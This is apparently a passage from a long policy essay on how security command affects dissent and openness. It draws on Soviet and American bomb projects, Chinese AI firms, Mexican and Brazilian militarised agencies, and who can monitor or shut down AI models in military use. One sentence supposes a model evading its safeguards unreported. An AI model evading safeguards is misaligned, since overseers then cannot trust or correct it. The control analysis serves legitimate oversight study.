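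One committee member, the famous physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, did object. He wrote to Stalin in late 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who waves his baton without understanding the score. He also wanted the Soviet Union to look for a cheaper route of its own instead of following the Americans. Stalin let him leave the committee, and in 1946 Kapitsa lost his institute and withdrew to his country house, where he worked in a makeshift laboratory until after Stalin's death. He escaped prison, reportedly because Stalin forbade Beria to harm him. Unlike the Chicago scientists' petition, Kapitsa's objection reached the country's leader, but he could send it only because Stalin already valued him, and it did not change how Beria ran the project.

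People outside the project had no way to object. From 1949 to 1951 the plutonium plant in the Urals dumped large amounts of radioactive waste into the Techa river, where villagers downstream got their drinking water. The plant's existence was secret, so the villagers couldn't have known what it was doing.

Historians and participants disagree about why the Soviet bomb project succeeded. Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. After the Soviet collapse, retired intelligence officers claimed much more of the credit, and physicists who had worked on the bomb objected. Some of those physicists, including Yulii Khariton, who led the weapons laboratory, also remembered Beria as a very capable organiser, while others stressed the fear he inspired. Both accounts can be true, but nobody can say how much of the project's speed came from terror and how much from money,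 talent and stolen designs.

Beria himself fit the model's description of a dangerous subordinate. Stalin took the police ministry away from him within months but left him in charge of the bomb project. After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria's colleagues arrested him and accused him, among much else, of arranging the first hydrogen bomb test without telling them. They had strong motives to discredit him, but if the charge was true, a security chief had made a major decision about the country's most powerful weapon without the other leaders' knowledge.

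### Prison design bureaus

Stalin's police dealt with doubts about experts' loyalty by imprisoning them. In prison design bureaus called sharashkas, arrested engineers worked under guard on aircraft, rockets and other equipment. They had better food than prisoners in the labour camps and some hope of release. The police opened the first sharashkas around 1930, and Beria expanded the system after he took over the secret police in 1938.

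Andrei Tupolev, the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designer, spent nearly four years in custody and designed the Tu-2, a successful wartime bomber, in a sharashka, or prison design bureau. His fellow prisoner Leonid Kerber later wrote that Beria had wanted a huge four-engined dive bomber, but that Tupolev successfully argued for a smaller aircraft. A prisoner could evidently dispute a technical decision, at least if he had Tupolev's standing and a better proposal, but he could not refuse to design bombers.

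The system looks much less efficient once the harm done by the arrests is included. In 1938 the police shot the two leaders of the main rocket research institute, Ivan Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak. Sergei Korolev, who later led the team that launched Sputnik, nearly died in the Kolyma labour camps before his transfer to Tupolev's bureau. Prisoners also designed aircraft that never went into production. Much of what the public knows about daily life in the bureaus comes from survivors' memoirs, and survivors tended to be the people whose work the police had valued.

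### Physicists and geneticists

Unlike the physicists building the atomic bomb, Soviet geneticists had no weapon to offer the state. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the concept of the gene, promised Stalin quick improvements in harvests. The police arrested his most distinguished critic, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and Vavilov died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, at a meeting whose main speech Stalin had edited, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's leaders supported him. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and many biologists lost their jobs.

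Soviet physicists seemed to be the next target. Officials and some university physicists planned a conference for March 1949 to condemn "idealism" in relativity and quantum mechanics, but the authorities cancelled it at the last moment. In Holloway's account, Beria asked Kurchatov whether these theories were idealist, and Kurchatov replied that rejecting them would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin is supposed to have told Beria to leave the physicists in peace because "we can always shoot them later".

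These remarks come from later recollections, and historians disagree about how far the bomb explains the outcome. Alexei Kojevnikov, in *Stalin's Great Science* (2004), placed the dispute within a long rivalry between physicists at Moscow University and the Academy of Sciences, and warned against treating it as a simple copy of the attack on genetics. Biologists had also quarrelled among themselves, and some used the Party against their rivals. Physicists had not always been safe. The police shot the theorist Matvei Bronstein in 1938 and held Lev Landau, a future Nobel laureate, for a year.

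Still, the bomb probably gave physicists protection that geneticists lacked. Stalin needed them, and a nuclear test would quickly show whether their theories worked. A false theory of plant breeding could survive for years because its supporters could always blame bad harvests on weather, poor farming or sabotage. In the late 1950s, while Lysenko was still powerful, physicists shared some of their protection by giving geneticists a place to work at Kurchatov's institute.

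Holloway thought the physics community was the nearest thing to an independent civil society in Stalin's Soviet Union. Its independence had narrow limits. Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, publicly helped defeat the election of one of Lysenko's allies to the Academy in 1964. But after he published an essay abroad in 1968 calling for intellectual freedom and an end to the arms race, officials removed him from secret work. In 1980 they banished him from Moscow.

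### Russia's treason cases

Russia's present government also depends on scientists it imprisons. On 5 May 2026 a court in Novosibirsk sentenced Valery Zvegintsev, aged 82, and Vladislav Galkin, 71, to 12½ years each for treason. Both studied flight at more than five times the speed of sound, the science behind the hypersonic missiles that President Putin has boasted about. *Two more Russian hypersonic scientists are convicted of treason*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, counts at least ten treason cases against scientists in this field over the past decade. Two colleagues from Zvegintsev's institute received 14 and 15 years in 2024.

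The evidence is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the men passed on something harmful. According to The Moscow Times' *Novosibirsk Court Jails 2 Hypersonic Researchers for Treason* (2026), the state news agency TASS traced the case to an article on gas dynamics in an Iranian journal. Zvegintsev's institute said reviewers had always checked his work for classified information. Supporters say the security services had approved the accused scientists' publications and foreign trips in advance. If so, the same services could later call approved work treason, even if the scientist followed every rule.

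The investigations also turn colleagues against one another. The Insider's *“Hypersonics case” becomes Russia’s largest treason case against scientists* lists Alexander Kuranov, who cooperated with investigators and reportedly testified against at least two other scientists. He received seven years, although the minimum for treason is 12. Valery Golubkin wrote from prison that his supervisor had made a deal and given evidence against him. Golubkin's lawyer said the case concerned publicly available reports for a European project. Golubkin and the supervisor each got 12 years. At least two other defendants died before a verdict, including Dmitry Kolker, a 54-year-old laser physicist.

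The loyalty-competence model doesn't explain these cases well, because elderly aerodynamicists posed no threat to Putin's power. Security officers may advance their careers by finding spies, or the government may want to frighten everyone else with foreign contacts. In 2023 some of Zvegintsev's colleagues still dared to protest as a group, warning in an open letter that the prosecutions were damaging Russian science and deterring young people from the field, but the prosecutions continued. In July 2026 a Moscow judge ordered the detention of a space researcher on treason charges (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations*, 2026).

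### The army and the Party in China's AI companies

China relies mostly on companies to develop its AI, and officials have several ways to influence them. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, the armed forces, universities and civilian firms are supposed to share technology, facilities and talent. Xi took charge of a central commission for it in 2017. That year, a National Intelligence Law required all organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work.

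In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that Chinese leaders were still struggling to carry out military-civil fusion, because state-owned arms makers protected their business and private firms had trouble getting military contracts. They were disputing American officials' descriptions of the policy, which sometimes made it sound as if every Chinese laboratory belonged to the army. But when Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), they found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

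For most of these Chinese companies, the army is a customer, as the Pentagon is for American laboratories. But when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it published its reasons, sued the government and won one of its two cases. No Chinese AI company is known to have done anything similar, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

The Party also has organisations inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate these branches. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private ones, the branch often does little more than hold study sessions and maintain relations with officials, though outsiders can rarely see how much influence it has. The state can gain a more formal say by buying a small stake. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of the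 main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and got one of the three seats on its board.

The Party can use a branch or a government director within a company to learn what the company is doing and to warn its managers early. This may make a formal order unnecessary, although neither the branch nor the director is a military commander.

### Travel limits on AI researchers

Chinese officials have become much more concerned about losing AI researchers and their knowledge. In 2025, they advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. By May 2026, certain staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long placed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and state-company executives, according to *China expands travel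 curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in *The Straits Times*. The authorities now decide which people in private AI firms to restrict by their importance to the country, as well as by their seniority and employer.

In September China extended the restrictions to some researchers' families. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives must get approval even for short trips. A researcher whose family has to stay behind is less likely to defect. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the rules cover.

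China has also made it easier to stop people from leaving. Under border rules that took effect on 15 September, officials can impose an exit ban on a citizen who breaks technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. A citizen who commits crimes against national security while abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years after returning. The government has said the rules don't target ordinary travellers, according to the Associated Press report *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), published by ABC News.

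Travel limits fit Zakharov's version of the model, in which able subordinates are less loyal because they have alternatives. The limits remove those alternatives without making the state employ less able people. They may also backfire, because they give ambitious engineers a reason to emigrate early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to keep.

### Open weights without open debate

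Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba nevertheless give away some of their most valuable work by publishing the weights of many of their leading models, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't do with theirs.

Chinese AI companies have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Foreign customers who wouldn't send data to a Chinese service may still run a Chinese model on their own machines, and outside developers find faults and build tools for it. It also helps that these users supply their own computers, because US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that publishing was more a matter of culture than of business, and that it earned a company respect and attracted talent.

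The Chinese government has reasons to let companies publish their models' weights. Wide use of Chinese models gives China influence over a technology that American companies would otherwise dominate, and Beijing has promoted open-source software in its national plans since 2021. Published weights also pose little immediate threat to the Party, because companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it with the authorities and keep its answers within political limits, whether or not its weights are published.

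Publishing weights does give up some control. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions about subjects that China censors, and released the result. Without asking the developer, foreign researchers can also test a downloaded model for dangerous abilities much more thoroughly than a closed one. A downloadable model from an authoritarian country can therefore be more open to outside testing than a closed model from a democracy.

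Someone who downloads an open-weight model learns little about the organisation that made it. They can't tell from the weights which data the developer used, what went wrong in training, whether an engineer objected to the release, or what the company has told the army. DeepSeek's staff can publish technical papers, and Chinese scientists do write about the dangers of advanced AI. But it would be far riskier for them to campaign against a government AI policy, as over a thousand employees of American companies did when they asked Washington for a way to slow development. Chinese companies can also publish weights only as long as Beijing allows it. If officials came to regard the weights as a strategic secret, they could restrict publication, and the companies would have no independent court to appeal to.

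### Police contracts and AI innovation

Authoritarian control can help a technology advance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that political control and innovation in facial recognition strengthened each other in China.

"AI-tocracy", a study of China, combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts and the software records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (a large local district) rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases by its police and other public-security bodies rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

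Some other local change might raise both unrest and purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used weather to predict when protests would happen. They reasoned that a thunderstorm affects whether people demonstrate but not, by itself, how much software the police buy. This gave an estimate of 0.35 to 0.38. They also found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more AI for public security, which suggests that the technology helped to suppress protest.

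To measure the effect on innovation, the researchers followed companies before and after their first contract from a public-security body in an area with recent unrest. Two years after the contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Companies produced more for both commercial and government customers, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts from other public bodies in the same areas, such as hospitals and schools, had a smaller effect. Companies without contracts didn't seem to suffer.

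The results have several weaknesses. The researchers couldn't observe officials' motives, so they inferred a political motive from the timing of a contract. They counted software releases, which they acknowledged were mostly small improvements. Their program correctly identified a product's intended customer only about 72% of the time. The weather estimate depends partly on how a computer randomly divides the data. Across 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, still above the simpler figure of 0.20.

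Facial recognition may also be an unusually favourable case. Police can give a company huge numbers of pictures to train on, and both police and shops can use the improved product. The study doesn't measure whether engineers could object to how the technology was used, the most important question for dissent. It does show that a company can keep inventing while its work helps a government silence other people. Beraja and colleagues point out that state demand can also drive innovation in a democracy, as DARPA's did with the internet.

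### Academic freedom and patents

A much broader study, *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024), points the other way. It compared 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, using an index that scores academic freedom from 0 to 1. The index is based on the judgements of more than 2,000 experts, who rated matters such as scholars' freedom to choose their research and universities' freedom from surveillance.

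Audretsch and colleagues tested whether a country patented more, relative to others, after its own academic freedom improved. They controlled for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in the same year. A rise of one standard deviation in academic freedom was associated with 41% more patent applications two years later, and with 29% more citations to the country's patents after adjusting for the number of patents. When they also adjusted for income, population and migration, the increases fell to about 32% and 21%.

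The researchers interpret the relationship as cause and effect, but the evidence for that is weaker than the sample size suggests. Countries often free their universities at the same time as their courts, press and markets, any of which could encourage invention. To address this, the researchers predicted academic freedom from a country's earlier level of democracy. That works only if democracy affects patents through academic freedom alone, and they concede that some research finds a direct effect. Predicting academic freedom from its own earlier level helps to rule out reverse causation, but not a lasting influence on both academic freedom and patents. Experts rating a country's distant past may also have been influenced by knowing what happened later.

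China is an obvious exception. Its score in 2021 was below 0.25, yet it is among the countries that file the most patents. Patent counts are a poor guide to weapons research, because they also reflect subsidies and legal habits and leave out inventions that a government keeps secret.

The findings about Chinese police contracts and about academic freedom can both be right because they concern different things. A government can speed up work on one technology by supplying money, data and a guaranteed customer, but knowing in advance which questions scientists in every other field should be free to ask is much harder. The Soviet political system, for example, produced an atomic bomb but also held back genetics research for a generation.

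### Separating dictatorship from military command

These cases combine security command with rule by a leader or party that nobody can lawfully remove. A democracy considering a national AI project would want to keep these two causes apart. The table sorts the main examples by both.

| | Security officials in command | Others in command |
|---|---|---|
| **Dictatorship** | Soviet bomb project: technical argument among insiders, strict secrecy, and prison or death as a possible penalty | Soviet genetics: a whole field suppressed by the Party; Chinese AI companies: published weights, censorship and travel limits |
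| **Democracy** | Manhattan Project: strict secrecy and a blocked petition, but scientists could resign and later lobby Congress | US AI companies: trade secrets and restrictive exit agreements, but also lawsuits and open letters |

Both countries' bomb projects kept their work secret from the public and compartmentalised it, so these practices probably come from security command. Official scientific doctrine and exit bans on civilians appear under dictatorship even where no general or police chief runs the laboratory. In the Soviet Union, Beria's authority protected physicists from the Party's ideologists. Transferring a laboratory from the Party to the security services could therefore allow more technical debate while restricting everything else.

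The case of General Groves shows how much the surrounding institutions matter. In October 1942 he drafted a letter asking for Leo Szilard, the physicist who later organised the petition, to be interned as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Groves had as little patience with difficult scientists as Beria did, but Henry Stimson, the civilian Secretary of War, would not agree to the internment, and Szilard went on working. This comparison uses very few cases, and both bomb projects took place during or just after a terrible war, so it can't reliably measure the effect of either cause.

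Democracies can use some of these methods too. An elected leader can put a trusted loyalist in charge of experts, but has less reason to fear able people, because officials who fall out with a president usually lose their jobs rather than their lives. The US government can limit scientists' foreign contacts and withdraw their clearances. A democratic government could also treat useful dissenters leniently only while it needed them, which would give little security to anyone it could replace.

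Soviet physicists had some protection because Stalin could not get a bomb without them. But if AI systems come to do much of the research, a ruler will need fewer scientists, and those who remain will have less bargaining power.

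## What happens when civilian agencies are run by the military

The Soviet and American bomb projects differed in far more than who commanded them. A closer comparison changes only who runs an agency, within one country and under the same courts and press. Mexico and Brazil have both put officers in charge of civilian work since 2018. In Colombia, two researchers arranged for soldiers to patrol randomly chosen city blocks. Only the Colombian study can largely rule out other explanations. Presidents tend to send officers to agencies that are already in trouble or that they want to control more closely, so bad results under those officers may have causes that predate them.

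### Mexico's ports and customs

Andrés Manuel López Obrador, president of Mexico from 2018 to 2024, gave the armed forces many civilian jobs. According to El Cronista's *Incremento del 41,5% en el presupuesto militar de México*, these included public works, state companies, airports, customs and the Maya Train, a railway around the Yucatán peninsula. Military trust funds, which hold money outside the ordinary annual budget, grew by 1,077% to 81.2 billion pesos.

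López Obrador argued that officers would end the corruption and smuggling that civilians had tolerated in the ports. The navy has seized 833 tonnes of chemicals used to make drugs, according to Infobae's *El despliegue de la Marina limita la expansión del tráfico de drogas* (2026), and helped set up a system that tracks such chemicals from import onwards. By 2026 it coordinated 18 customs offices. Excélsior's *Semar amplía control de puertos, aduanas y puntos estratégicos* reports that customs inspected 78,475 of about 1.12 million containers (7%) of Chinese goods over ten months. These are the government's own figures, and they measure activity rather than success in reducing smuggling, since a rise in seizures can mean better inspection or more smuggling.

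Accusations against senior naval officers have undermined the hope that officers would resist corruption. In September 2025 the authorities arrested Vice Admiral Manuel Roberto Farías Laguna. Prosecutors accuse him and his brother, a rear admiral, of leading a network that brought fuel through the ports disguised as other products to avoid tax. Both are nephews by marriage of Rafael Ojeda, López Obrador's secretary of the navy. Mexican newspapers reported that another rear admiral, Fernando Guerrero Alcántar, had warned Ojeda about the brothers in 2024, while Ojeda was still secretary. Gunmen killed Guerrero that November. The reports don't prove that he was killed because of his warning, and the attorney general said Ojeda had asked for an investigation himself. Still, an officer who objected through the chain of command had to complain to a relative of the people he was accusing.

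Civilian supervision of the armed forces did not grow with their new duties. *Transformación militarizada* (2023), a report by the Washington human rights organisation WOLA, found no effective civilian controls over them, although it recorded fewer serious abuses by soldiers than before 2012. López Obrador created the National Guard, a police force, in 2019. According to Nexos, its commander gained power over decisions that had belonged to the civilian security secretary. The Supreme Court struck down the Guard's transfer to the defence ministry in 2023, but Congress amended the constitution the following year to allow it.

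### The decree on national security

On 22 November 2021 López Obrador declared the government's building projects a matter of public interest and national security. The Supreme Court's minutes reproduce the wording (SCJN, *Sesión Pública Núm. 52*, 2023). The decree covered railways, ports, airports, energy, water, health, tourism, telecommunications and anything else the government considered a priority. Agencies had five working days to grant a provisional permit, and if they didn't reply, the permit was granted automatically. The builders then had a year to obtain the final permit. Pisanty (2024) points out that this allowed construction to start without an environmental impact statement.

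López Obrador said the decree would stop his opponents from blocking the works and had "nothing to do with transparency" (Vocero, 2021). Mexico's independent transparency institute, INAI, sued. In December 2021 the Court suspended the decree's effect on information while it considered the case, and on 18 May 2023 it ruled the decree unconstitutional by eight votes to three.

The judges disagreed about the label's effect. Mexican officials must show that releasing a document would cause real harm before they can withhold it. The lead opinion conceded that the decree classified nothing and left this test in place. But the decree gave every agency a ready-made reason to refuse requests about an open-ended list of projects, and it might discourage people from asking. The hurried permits also shortened the time the public had to see environmental studies and comment on them.

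The three dissenters answered that the decree only sped up permits and that the Court was striking it down over a misuse that might never happen. One of them, Yasmín Esquivel, added that a discouraging effect is enormously difficult to prove. Javier Laynez, in the majority, thought it somewhat naive to ignore the immediate results, which he expected to be secrecy and no-bid contracts.

The dissenters were right about the text, but the government was already using the national security label much as Laynez feared. In July 2022 it invoked national security to resume work on a stretch of the Maya Train that a judge had suspended. Officials had also cited security to hide routine spending. Romandía (2023) describes officials refusing to name a supplier because, they said, disclosure could endanger the supplier's staff and compromise national security. INAI found the refusal poorly supported,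 and after a long process Romandía obtained the documents, which showed the same people and companies still receiving millions of pesos.

The ruling had limited effect. The Court (SCJN, 2023) declared the whole decree invalid but did not make its decision retroactive, so permits already granted stood. On the day of the vote, López Obrador issued a narrower decree that gave the same security status to three airports, the Maya Train and a rail corridor across the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, according to Vocero (2023). The armed forces were to run all of them.

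Military command can't be the whole explanation, because a president wrote both decrees and the first also applied to civilian agencies. Elected politicians also removed the two institutions that had resisted. Congress abolished INAI in March 2025, and a newly elected Supreme Court took office that September. The new court included two of the three dissenters and none of the eight judges who had formed the majority.

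### What the data on access can show

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how the ports and customs offices answered requests for information before and after the navy arrived. That would be a fair test of openness, but it would be hard to do well, because refusals are only one way to withhold information. CASEDE, a Mexican research group on security and democracy, compiled the replies to 27,097 requests to the federal prosecutor's office, a civilian agency, up to 2015. The office refused 7.4% as secret or confidential, but in another 8.4% it said the information didn't exist. An agency could therefore become more secretive without refusing more requests, by keeping fewer records or denying that it had them.

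Recent figures from Artículo 19 (2026), a free-expression group, have a further problem because they compare requests in the eight months before and after the transparency law changed in 2025. Any difference may come from the new law and the loss of INAI, regardless of who ran the agency.

### Brazil's Health Ministry in 2020

President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil dismissed his health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, in April 2020, and Mandetta's successor, Nelson Teich, resigned in May after less than a month. Both were doctors who had resisted Bolsonaro's enthusiasm for chloroquine, a malaria drug with no proven benefit against Covid-19. General Eduardo Pazuello, an active-duty army logistics officer with no medical training, took over. He brought in more than 20 military appointees, according to press counts, and made a retired colonel his deputy. Within a week of Teich's departure, the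 ministry recommended chloroquine even for mild cases.

On Friday 5 June the ministry stopped publishing the total numbers of cases and deaths and published only the new ones each day. The opposition parties challenged this in the Supreme Court. Late on Monday Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered the ministry to restore the totals within 48 hours, according to BloombergQuint's *Brazil Judge Orders Virus Data Release Amid Cover-Up Allegations*. He held that the constitution obliges the state to give society the information it needs (Cleber Toledo's *STF determina que Ministério da Saúde volte a publicar dados da Covid-19*). The ministry complied on Tuesday, when the death toll stood at 38,406. The full court upheld the order unanimously in November, as Congresso em Foco reported.

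The ministry had difficulty hiding the totals because state health departments counted the cases and sent the numbers to Brasília. Within days, several news organisations had agreed to collect the figures from the states and publish their own totals, and they would have continued even if the Court had ruled the other way.

Civilians supplied the motive and some of the argument for the change, and the ministry under Pazuello carried it out. Bolsonaro defended the change in public and had complained about the evening news coverage of the death toll. Carlos Wizard, a businessman whom Pazuello had recruited as an adviser, claimed that states were inflating their death counts.

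The two roles are easier to tell apart in the dispute over vaccines. On 20 October Pazuello announced that Brazil would buy 46 million doses of CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine that the Butantan Institute in São Paulo was to produce. According to a party's complaint in *ADPF 754 / DF* (2020), a case before Brazil's Supreme Court (STF), Bolsonaro then forbade the ministry to sign. Pazuello appeared beside him in a video and said it was simple: one man gives the orders and the other obeys. But the ministry did sign a contract for the same number of doses in January 2021.

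General Pazuello's own judgement was sound, but he gave it up within a day. A loyal civilian might have done the same, and Pazuello could have resigned, since his post was a civilian one. But Bolsonaro had already tried two doctors as minister, and neither would go along with him. Pazuello, an officer trained to obey, did. One minister is weak evidence, but the case fits the idea that military command makes it easier for a political leader's mistakes to reach the people who carry them out.

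Pazuello also handled logistics poorly. In January 2021 hospitals in the Amazonian city of Manaus ran out of oxygen and patients suffocated, days after the ministry learned of the shortage. That May he joined a Bolsonaro rally while still on active duty. Army rules forbid taking part in political demonstrations, but the army did not discipline him, and it then tried to keep the file on the case secret for up to 100 years.

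### Soldiers on patrol in Cali

The best-designed study of soldiers doing civilian work is about policing, which is only loosely comparable to research because patrols involve no results to publish or experiments to stop. The study is still useful because it tests the general claim that soldiers will do a civilian job better than civilians.

For *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, Blair and Weintraub (2023) worked with the mayor's office and the army in Cali, Colombia. The army was already patrolling two violent districts. The researchers randomly chose 214 blocks for soldiers to visit, kept 275 others as a comparison group, and put 765 neighbouring blocks in a third group to check whether crime moved there. From 30 September to 18 November 2019, teams of six to eight soldiers went out on weekday evenings. They checked papers, searched people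 for drugs and weapons, and set up roadblocks. They were supposed to spend half an hour on each block roughly every six days, but their visits averaged 11 minutes.

The patrols had no measurable effect on crime while they lasted, even on weekday nights. In the six weeks after they ended, the patrolled blocks each had about 0.11 more recorded crimes than the comparison blocks, or 69% more. This difference is statistically significant by the usual test but not by a stricter one suited to how the blocks were chosen, so the patrols may not have increased crime at all. Residents didn't feel safer, although business owners may have.

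Evidence on abuse was mixed. Of 2,085 people who answered a survey during and just after the patrols, 72 reported physical or verbal abuse by police officers and 10 reported abuse by soldiers. Reports of police abuse were more common on the patrolled blocks. Blair and Weintraub suggest this may be because Colombian soldiers can detain suspects but only the police can arrest them, so the patrols gave the police more opportunities for abuse. Civilian observers who rode with the soldiers recorded one minor case of verbal abuse, and the prosecutors' records showed no increase.

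Those observers may have made the soldiers behave better, and seven weeks in one city is too little evidence to answer the general question. According to the Watson Institute's *Mano dura*, a second paper on the same patrols found that the patrols did less visible harm by weakening residents' commitment to democracy and the rule of law.

### Where military management has worked

Supporters of military management point to discipline, logistics and speed. According to Blair and Weintraub, advocates in Latin America also argue that soldiers often answer to stricter rules than the police and have more public trust. Mexico's army engineers built a new airport north of Mexico City in less than two and a half years and opened it in March 2022, though airlines were slow to use it.

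Other officers did better than Pazuello during the pandemic. In Portugal, Vice Admiral Henrique Gouveia e Melo took over a troubled vaccination campaign in February 2021, and by the autumn about 85% of the population was fully vaccinated, one of the highest rates in the world. In the United States, General Gustave Perna ran the logistics of Operation Warp Speed, which helped deliver Covid-19 vaccines within a year. A civilian scientist, Moncef Slaoui, chose which vaccines to back, and a civilian regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, decided whether they were safe enough to use. As in the Navy's reactor programme, the people responsible for the schedule did not judge safety. The manufacturers published their trial plans and results, and Perna publicly took the blame when states received fewer doses than they expected in December 2020.

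The US Army Corps of Engineers is probably the most instructive case, because it built the atomic bomb in secret and also builds dams and levees in the open. Officers command it, but nearly all its staff are civilians. Since 1970 it has had to publish environmental studies of its major projects, and opponents regularly challenge them in court. In 2000 Donald Sweeney, an economist at the Corps, disclosed that his superiors had altered a study to justify larger locks on the upper Mississippi. He could take his evidence to a federal office outside the Army, and the Army's inspector general later confirmed that officers had manipulated the analysis. The public therefore learned that officers had put pressure on an expert. The same organisation ran the Manhattan Project, so the difference in openness came from the law that applied to the work.

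### From agencies to an AI laboratory

The effect of a broad security label is the lesson that applies best to an AI laboratory. Mexican officials could cite national security for a railway because the decree allowed it, and the same could happen with other kinds of projects. If a US president declared all frontier AI development a national security matter, officials could give a similar reason for not answering questions about a failed safety test or an overpriced contract. American judges usually defer to the government on security secrets, so that reason might work better in the United States than it did in Mexico.

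Brazil's experience is less encouraging for AI than its outcome suggests. The public noticed the missing totals the same day, and 27 state-level health departments held the underlying numbers. A laboratory's test results, however, may exist only on its own computers. If officers stopped reporting how often a model evaded its safeguards, outsiders might not know that the figure had existed, and a court cannot order the government to restore it unless someone asks.

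These cases provide very little evidence about whether officers would do good research or allow it. Customs, vaccination and patrols are mostly routine work, where a manager can recognize and measure success. Officers in Mexico and Brazil also took over jobs from civilians, while an AI project would probably keep its civilian researchers and put officers above them, as Groves did. Those researchers would be much harder to replace than customs staff, and they could threaten to leave for another company. They would therefore have more influence over a general than Brazil's health officials had over Pazuello, as long as another company was still doing the work.

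## Who can direct or stop an AI system in a laboratory and in the armed forces

Researchers under a general's command can argue, delay or resign. When a commander relies on an AI model instead, how far it obeys depends on how its developers trained it, so part of the power to refuse an order passes from the staff to whoever controls the model.

### From training to shutdown

A company trains a model on huge amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to behave in particular ways, such as refusing to help make a nerve agent. Many developers write down the behaviour they want. After deployment, the company monitors how customers use the model, updates it and can withdraw it.

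A company's control over its model depends mostly on where the model runs. A model that serves the public runs on computers the company owns or rents, so staff can study misuse, ban a customer or replace the model overnight. A classified network is cut off from the public internet, and only people with security clearance can use it. The military may also hold the weights itself, because it bought them, downloaded an open-weight model or trained its own. It can then do anything to the model that a developer could, if it has the expertise and the computers.

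| | Laboratory serving the public | Laboratory supplying a classified network | Model the military holds and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company decides | The company decides, but the buyer can ask for a special version | The military can retrain its copy, though someone else may have trained the original |
| Behaviour rules | The company writes them and often publishes them | The company's training and the contract set them; the public may see neither | The military writes them and can classify them |
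| Deployment | The company chooses when and to whom | Officials approve the model for their network | Officials choose where to use it, including in weapons |
| Monitoring | The company can inspect use and ban customers | Officials keep the records; the company sees what the contract allows | Officials only |
| Updates | The company can change the model at any time | The company offers new versions; officials test and accept them | Officials change it or leave it alone |
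| Shutdown | The company can withdraw it at once | Officials can switch it off; the company may only be able to stop supplying new versions | Officials only |

### What a supplier can still see and change

Contracts for classified networks differ a good deal in how much control they leave the AI company. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or access a copy once it had delivered it. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of the safety systems around them, and that cleared OpenAI staff would stay involved. Because the deployment is secret, outsiders can't check how this arrangement works in practice.

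Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, could make such arrangements harder to keep. It directs security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that missions depend on, or materially modify it, without the government's knowledge and approval. Read literally, this covers a filter that the supplier runs to block certain requests, so the company could keep the filter only with the government's permission. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

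A supplier with no say over operations would still have reason to watch how its model performs. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction on AI coding tools, which took effect on 8 September 2026. Suppliers may not use government data or prompts to train models for anyone outside the Pentagon, and officials must be able to audit and monitor the tools. These rules protect secrets, but they also limit what a developer learns about its product's faults.

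Faults in a military AI system may appear only after deployment. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that a model that advises commanders may get worse over time without its users noticing. The engineers best able to explain such errors can't help unless someone reports the errors to them.

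### Rules the laboratories have published

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The company compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

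OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in what the company calls a chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's, though a military commander would presumably want a different ranking.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how a company's limit on the use of its technology can depend on its customer's policy. OpenAI said that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. In the contract wording it released, however, the ban applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI added that the contract uses the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limit. To enforce the limit, OpenAI would need to know what the Pentagon was doing.

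Companies can also drop their own rules. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

### A company's veto and a commander's free hand

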